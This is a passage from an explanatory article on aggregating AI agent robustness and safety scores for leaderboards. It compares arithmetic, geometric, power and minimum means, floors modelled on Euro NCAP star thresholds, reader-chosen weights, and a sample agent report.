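Researchers have tested this more directly with food labels, by randomly assigning people to see a summary or separate ratings. *Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Egnell, Talati and colleagues, 2018) reports an online experiment with about 12,000 people in 12 countries. Participants saw sets of three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals with no nutrition label on the front and ranked each set by nutritional quality. They then ranked each set again with one of five labels, chosen at random.

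Two of the labels correspond closely to a composite score and a table. Nutri-Score combines several nutrients into one grade from A to E, while Multiple Traffic Lights gives separate red, amber or green ratings for fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt. Nutri-Score improved people's rankings the most, and Multiple Traffic Lights came second.

This is good evidence that a summary grade helps people rank products by overall quality, but weaker evidence for single scores in general. The Health Star Rating, which also sums up a food in one rating, did worse than the traffic lights, so a summary's design matters as well as its brevity. Some of the researchers had helped develop Nutri-Score.

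The task favoured a summary grade. Participants had to judge overall nutritional quality, which the grade reports directly, while people shown traffic lights had to weigh four ratings against one another. A shopper with high blood pressure needs to compare salt in particular. A cereal can have more salt than another and still get a better grade because it has less sugar, so choosing by grade could lead this shopper to buy the saltier one. Traffic lights show the salt rating separately, but the experiment didn't test whether people with such a need find the right rating and act on it.

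Choosing an agent for the travel company is like the second task. An experiment could describe the company to people, including the fact that half of its disturbed tasks involve tool faults, and ask them to choose between agents A and B. One group would see only the composite and would have to guess, because the two agents are tied. A second group would see the table, and a third would see the table with the composite above it. The third group matters most for leaderboard design, because it would show how many people read the row for tool faults despite the tie.

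## Summaries that keep weak families visible

In Princeton's GAIA results, agent 7 has retention ratios of 1.00 under tool faults, 0.94 under changed formats and 0.70 under rewording. Agent 8 has 0.81, 0.97 and 0.84. Agent 7 ranks higher by arithmetic mean, 0.880 to 0.873, even though its lowest ratio is 0.70 and agent 8's is 0.81. To keep such a weakness visible, testers can change the composite score so that a weak perturbation family lowers it more, or print the weakest result beside it.

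Agent 7 still completes more tasks in every condition, so each rule below would rank it first if testers applied the rule to success rates instead.

### Geometric and power means

The geometric mean multiplies the k results and takes the k-th root:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₖ)^(1/k)

Under the geometric mean, agent 7 scores 0.870 and agent 8 scores 0.871, which reverses their order under the arithmetic mean. Agent 7 has the higher arithmetic mean because it leads by 0.19 on tool faults and trails by a total of 0.17 on the other two families. The geometric mean depends on ratios instead of differences. Agent 7's tool-fault result is 1.235 times agent 8's, but agent 8's other two results are 1.032 and 1.200 times agent 7's, and those multiply to 1.238. The gap of 0.14 on rewording counts for more in the geometric mean because it is a large fraction of a low score.

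The new ranking is no more reliable than the old one. Princeton publishes the ratios to two decimals, so agent 7's rewording result of 0.70 could be 0.704, which would put it back in first place.

The product inside the formula is the share of clean successes an agent would keep if all three disturbances hit the same task and each caused failures independently. For both agents, that share is about 66%. The arithmetic mean is the better summary when disturbances occur one at a time.

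The geometric mean penalizes moderate weaknesses only slightly. Agent 7 loses 30% of its success under rewording, yet its geometric mean is only 0.01 below its arithmetic mean. The penalty is larger when one result is close to zero. *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that produce long videos, compares results of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) with (1, 0.75, 0.05). Both sets have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.600 and 0.335.

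A single zero makes the whole score zero, as *When Agents Fail* (2026) notes about its own index. Zeros are quite likely when an agent has few clean successes to lose, as Hunyuan-3-High did on Toolathlon. Testers usually avoid the problem by putting a small positive number in place of zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates organisations on their use of AI tokens, uses 10⁻⁹, and Zhang and colleagues use 0.05. The choice matters a great deal for an agent that fails every task in one family and is perfect in the rest:

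| Number used in place of zero | Score with 3 families | Score with 12 families |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.78 |

An agent can also score higher with a missing result than with a bad one. When a component is missing, Zhang and colleagues drop it and rescale the remaining weights. In one of their worked cases, the score is 64.0 when a component is missing and 25.4 when that component is measured as zero. They therefore report how much evidence is present and warn against ranking partial results alongside complete ones.

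Multiplication can also let one component cap the total score. Zhang and colleagues multiply their quality and process scores by completeness, which measures how much of the requested video the agent delivered. The agent Codex averaged 0.616 on quality, ahead of Claude Code's 0.513, but its completeness was 0.136, compared with 0.814 for Claude Code. Codex's total was 8.5 out of 100, and Claude Code's was 47.9. Such a cap makes sense when the other components are worth little without the one that sets it, but multiplying scores can also reward the wrong behaviour. CARLA's old driving score, for example, favoured cars that stopped early.

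The power mean includes all these averages in one formula with an adjustable exponent p:

M_p = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₖ^p) / k)^(1/p)

The power mean with exponent p equals the arithmetic mean when p is 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the lowest result as p falls towards minus infinity.

| Rule | Agent 7 | Agent 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 0.880 | 0.873 |
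| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| Power mean with p = −5 | 0.816 | 0.859 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The order changes at a p of about 0.1. *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation* (2026) uses this exponent to grade individual statements more strictly or leniently. In its example, the same verdicts give 0.867 at p = 1 and 0.809 at p = −5. Adjusting the exponent is useful when testers know how strict they want to be, but few people could say whether their deployment calls for −1 or −5. The resulting score is also hard to interpret, since agent 7's 0.816 doesn't represent a proportion of anything.

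### The minimum and its bias

If the summary score is the minimum, min(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ), a high score on one family cannot offset a low score on another. Agent 7 drops from seventh to ninth of the 12 GAIA agents under this rule. A minimum of 0.81 means that every family in the test scored at least 0.81.

But the minimum leaves out every other result. An agent with 0.70 in all three families would tie with agent 7, and improving two of the three would not change its score. The minimum also depends heavily on whichever family testers make hardest. Rewording is the lowest result for eight of the 12 GAIA agents, so ranking them by the minimum is mostly ranking them by rewording.

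Chance causes a further problem. Suppose an agent is equally good in 12 families, and each measured result has a standard error of 8 percentage points, as with 5 successes in 25 tasks. Some results will come out too high and others too low, and the minimum always picks the lowest. If the errors are independent, it falls about 13 points below the truth on average. The size of this bias depends on how many families and tasks there are:

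| Tasks per family | Standard error | 4 families | 12 families | 22 families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 points | 8 points too low | 13 points too low | 15 points too low |
| 100 | 4 points | 4 points too low | 7 points too low | 8 points too low |
| 400 | 2 points | 2 points too low | 3 points too low | 4 points too low |

Two laboratories could therefore test the same agent on 12 families, one with 25 tasks per family and the other with 400, and publish minimums about 10 points apart. Testing more families also tends to lower the minimum. If the families share tasks and their errors have a correlation of 0.4 as a result, the downward bias in the minimum for 12 families with 25 tasks each shrinks from 13 points to about 10.

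Testers can avoid this bias by using half of the tasks to find the lowest-scoring family and the other half to measure it. The second half gives a fair estimate because it wasn't used to choose the family. The estimate is less precise, however, since halving the tasks raises the standard error from 8 points to about 11. Partial pooling also reduces the bias.

### Floors

A floor is a minimum result that an agent must reach in every family. Evaluators can then rank the agents that pass by their mean, so good results outside the worst family still count. With a floor of 0.80 on retention ratios, agent 8 passes and agent 7 fails. With a floor of 0.70, both pass and agent 7 ranks higher.

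Car safety ratings already use a version of this rule. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) scores new cars out of 100 in four areas: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. A car needs 80% in every area for five stars, 70% for four, 60% for three, 50% for two and 40% for one. The thresholds are lower for safe driving in 2026 and 2027, and for crash avoidance in 2026, to give manufacturers time to adapt.

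Suppose a car scores 95 in the first three areas and 58 in post-crash safety. Euro NCAP weights the areas at 20%, 20%, 50% and 10%, so the car's weighted average is 91.3, but it gets only two stars. A car that scores 80 in all four areas gets five stars despite its lower average. Euro NCAP uses the weighted average only to choose the best cars in each class at the end of the year.

The rule still allows a little compensation, as up to five surplus points can move between neighbouring areas among the first three. Under the full thresholds, a car with 76 in safe driving and 85 in crash avoidance can move four surplus points from crash avoidance to safe driving to reach at least 80 in both. Euro NCAP's reasons are that compensation makes the rating more stable and that technologies in neighbouring areas partly address the same crashes. The same reasoning could justify limited compensation between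 perturbation families that overlap, such as typing errors and paraphrases.

A minimum score for each area still lets strong results offset weak ones within it. Rear impacts carry only 5 of the 100 points for crash protection, so a car could lose all five and still score 95. Euro NCAP therefore adds "backstops", one of which limits a car to four stars if any assessed body region is rated red, the worst colour. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains that a score of zero for a critical region, such as the head or neck, rules out a fifth star. An agent benchmark could similarly set a minimum score for tool faults as a whole and a backstop for plausible wrong values, because an average dominated by timeouts would hide failures on them.

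A floor can turn a small difference in success rate into the difference between passing and failing, so the result is sensitive to chance. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 8 points above the floor in all 12 families, and each measured rate has an independent standard error of 8 points. The agent clears the floor in any one family 84% of the time, but in all 12 only 13% of the time. Even with a margin of 16 points, it misses the floor in at least one family about a quarter of the time.

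Testers can decide in advance who bears the risk of an uncertain result. If an agent passes only when its whole confidence interval is above the minimum score, developers have a reason to run more tasks, and few unsafe agents get through. If an agent fails only when its whole interval is below the minimum, almost any agent will pass a very small test. The stricter rule is better where failures have serious consequences.

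### Safety outside the average

Princeton treats safety almost as a floor. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average and make it a hard constraint because of rare catastrophes. Princeton's *Methodology* page justifies this differently, on the grounds that breaking rules and failing tasks are different kinds of behaviour. That reason would justify a separate column, but only the concern about rare catastrophes justifies a limit that no other result can offset.

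The tracker's ranking doesn't apply such a limit. The safety score is also an average in its own way:

R_safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that causes severe harm in 1% of tasks therefore gets a safety score of 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. The tracker's second-ranked agent follows the rules in 94% of tasks and scores 0.47 for harm, where higher is better. Its safety score of about 0.97 looks excellent, even though its violations are on average slightly worse than medium. A threshold meant to prevent catastrophes would have to apply to the number of severe violations rather than to the safety score.

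Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot into production. They also argue that these requirements should rise with the agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful when a person checks its work but unacceptable when nobody does.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies hard limits to individual actions proposed by language models that advise operators of industrial plants. Each action must pass five checks: the record is complete, the evidence is valid, the model interprets the hazard correctly, the plant's rules permit the action, and its predicted physical consequences are acceptable. Only actions that pass all five get a weighted score, so a clear explanation can't make up for a forbidden action.

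Misra and colleagues leave a forbidden action's score blank instead of entering zero, which keeps the action out of the ranking. But an average over the remaining actions can mislead, because if a model fails the checks in the 40 hardest of 100 cases, its average covers only the 60 easier ones. Readers need the number of failures beside that average, and Misra and colleagues recommend publishing the number for each check.

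### Weights chosen by the reader

All the rules so far apply the same priorities for every reader. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) instead presents a leaderboard for language models that lets readers set the weights themselves and see how the ranking changes. The leaderboard covers task performance, speed, memory, fairness and robustness. It measures robustness by checking whether a model's answer stays the same after typing errors and small paraphrases.

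These metrics have different units, so Ma and colleagues convert each one into points of performance. They sort the models by performance, divide the difference in a metric between each pair of neighbours by their difference in performance, and average the results. This average is the exchange rate, and the score is

Dynascore = sum over metrics of (weight × metric / exchange rate)

By default, performance gets half the weight and the other four metrics get an eighth each. Under these weights, the model T5 ranked third in sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), and the much simpler FastText ranked last. When a reader moved weight to speed and memory, FastText rose to third, although its performance score was 53.3 against T5's 73.2.

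The conversion can make a weight almost meaningless. In question answering, the two best models differed by only 0.18 points of performance but by about 18 gigabytes of memory. That one pair raises the exchange rate from about 1.3 gigabytes per point to about 16. Saving 16 gigabytes then counts as about one point of performance, which adds only an eighth of a point to the final score at memory's default weight of 12.5%. Memory would therefore hardly affect the ranking at that weight. Retention ratios don't need this conversion because they already share a scale.

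Summaries should also report performance alongside robustness. A program that always gave the most common answer scored 100 for robustness, since its answer never changed. Under the default weights, it ranked above FastText in sentiment analysis, although its performance score was only 35.9. Ma and colleagues gave performance half of the weight because equal weights would favour such programs even more.

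Small changes in weights can matter as much for agents. Raising the weight of rewording from 33.3% to just over 36.4%, with tool faults and changed formats sharing the rest equally, puts agent 8 ahead of agent 7. Someone could choose custom weights to favour one agent, so Ma and colleagues advise publishing the weights and the other models' scores alongside any custom-weighted score.

Weights can't express every preference. Ma and colleagues describe an engineer who wants the smallest and fastest model that reaches 80% accuracy. A weighted average can't enforce that minimum, because enough speed can make up for lower accuracy. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) applies Dynascores to search systems but also describes setting a limit on cost or delay and ranking the systems that meet it by accuracy. These limits could differ between phones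 and data centres. A leaderboard for agents could let the travel company require 60% success under tool faults before ranking the remaining agents.

More recent work, such as *Who Defines "Best"?*, keeps the idea of reader choice. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that users doing open-ended creative work leave out their measure of whether an agent follows the same path each time.

### Stating the rule

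Since every rule for combining scores suits some readers and misleads others, publishers can at least say which one they used. Sankalp and Shlok Gilda proposed this in July 2026, in another paper titled *Position*. They object to the unexplained arithmetic mean, giving the example of a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency and 0.88 for coherence but 0.41 for factual accuracy. Its mean of 0.79 would look respectable to someone who didn't know that most of the facts were wrong.

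Their proposal describes rules by a "pessimism" parameter ρ, from 0 for the best result, through 0.5 for the arithmetic mean, to 1 for the minimum. To calculate a score, testers sort an agent's n results from best to worst, s₁ to sₙ, and give weights to the positions instead of the families:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

ρ = 1 − [(n − 1)w₁ + (n − 2)w₂ + … + 0 × wₙ] / (n − 1)

Weighting an agent's best family by one sixth, its middle one by one third and its worst by one half gives a ρ of 0.67. Agent 7 then scores 0.830 and agent 8 scores 0.847. If testers instead blend the mean and the minimum, agent 8 overtakes agent 7 when ρ reaches about 0.53. The plain mean has a ρ of 0.5, so a very slight preference for evenness is enough to change the ranking.

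Gilda and Gilda re-ranked 54 models on the ten tests of HELM Lite. The five best models by mean and the five best by minimum did not overlap, and one model moved 21 places. This shows that choosing between mean and minimum can change a ranking greatly, but it is weaker evidence that the minimum finds the more dependable models. One of the ten tests is translation, which HELM scores by overlap with a reference translation. Gilda and Gilda cite a score of 0.26 on it, far below the 0.9 or more that leading models get on some other tests. Ranking by the minimum may therefore mostly reflect translation scores.

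Their rule of thumb for choosing ρ is to use the minimum for qualities that depend on one another, since a coherent answer is of little use if it is false. For qualities that fail independently, such as performance in English and Spanish, they favour a rule that gives credit for each. Perturbation families usually affect different tasks, which favours an average, but a single task can combine a customer's badly worded request with a broken tool. For such tasks even the minimum can be too optimistic. Agent 7 has a minimum of 0.70, but it would keep only about 0.66 of its success if all three disturbances occurred together and caused failures independently.

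Misra and colleagues go further and make the full set of results the main output. An ADMITBench report gives the verdict on each check, the first check that failed and every other failure, with the aggregate score as a secondary summary. They argue that two systems can have the same aggregate score even though one misstates its confidence when evidence is poor and the other often picks a permitted but less useful action. They also recommend testing whether other plausible weights would change a comparison. Their August 2026 release covers two simulated plants and leaves comparisons between models to later work, so the case for this format still rests on arguments about design.

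### A report for one agent

A short report can put the headline, the worst family and the full table together without a new formula. Take agent A, which copes well with everything except tool faults. Suppose testers run it once on each of 200 clean tasks and once on each perturbed version in four families. Its report could begin like this:

- Headline: 68% success under perturbation (95% interval 63% to 73%), compared with 80% on clean runs (74% to 85%).
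- Worst family: tool faults, with 44% success (37% to 51%).
- Weights: 25% for each family, fixed before testing. With 50% for tool faults and the rest shared equally, the headline would be 60% (55% to 65%).
- Fault setting: the first tool call in each task returns a timeout.

The full table follows:

| Family | Weight | Completed | Success (95% interval) | Drop from clean, in points (95% interval) |
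|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 25% | 152 of 200 | 76% (70% to 81%) | 4 (−1 to 9) |
| Changed data format | 25% | 152 of 200 | 76% (70% to 81%) | 4 (−1 to 9) |
| Missing information | 25% | 152 of 200 | 76% (70% to 81%) | 4 (−1 to 9) |
| Tool fault | 25% | 88 of 200 | 44% (37% to 51%) | 36 (29 to 43) |

The success intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. The headline interval assumes that results on the same task have a correlation of 0.4 between families. For the drops, the example assumes that under tool faults agent A fails 76 tasks that it passed in the clean run and passes 4 that it failed. In each of the other families, these counts are 16 and 8.

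The travel company can see that the agent's weakness matches its main problem, and the second headline shows how much that weakness would affect it. An engineer can see that tool faults are the only family with a clear drop, since the other three intervals include zero. If the company had set a minimum of 50% under tool faults, agent A would miss it, but its interval extends just past that, to 51%, so more runs would be worth doing before rejecting the agent for that reason alone.

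For Agent B, the second line should instead read "no family clearly worse than the others". Its true success rate is 68% in all four families, but the lowest of four measured results would be about 3 points below that by chance, so its report might show 65% for changed data formats. Calling that its worst family would lead engineers to look for a weakness that doesn't exist.
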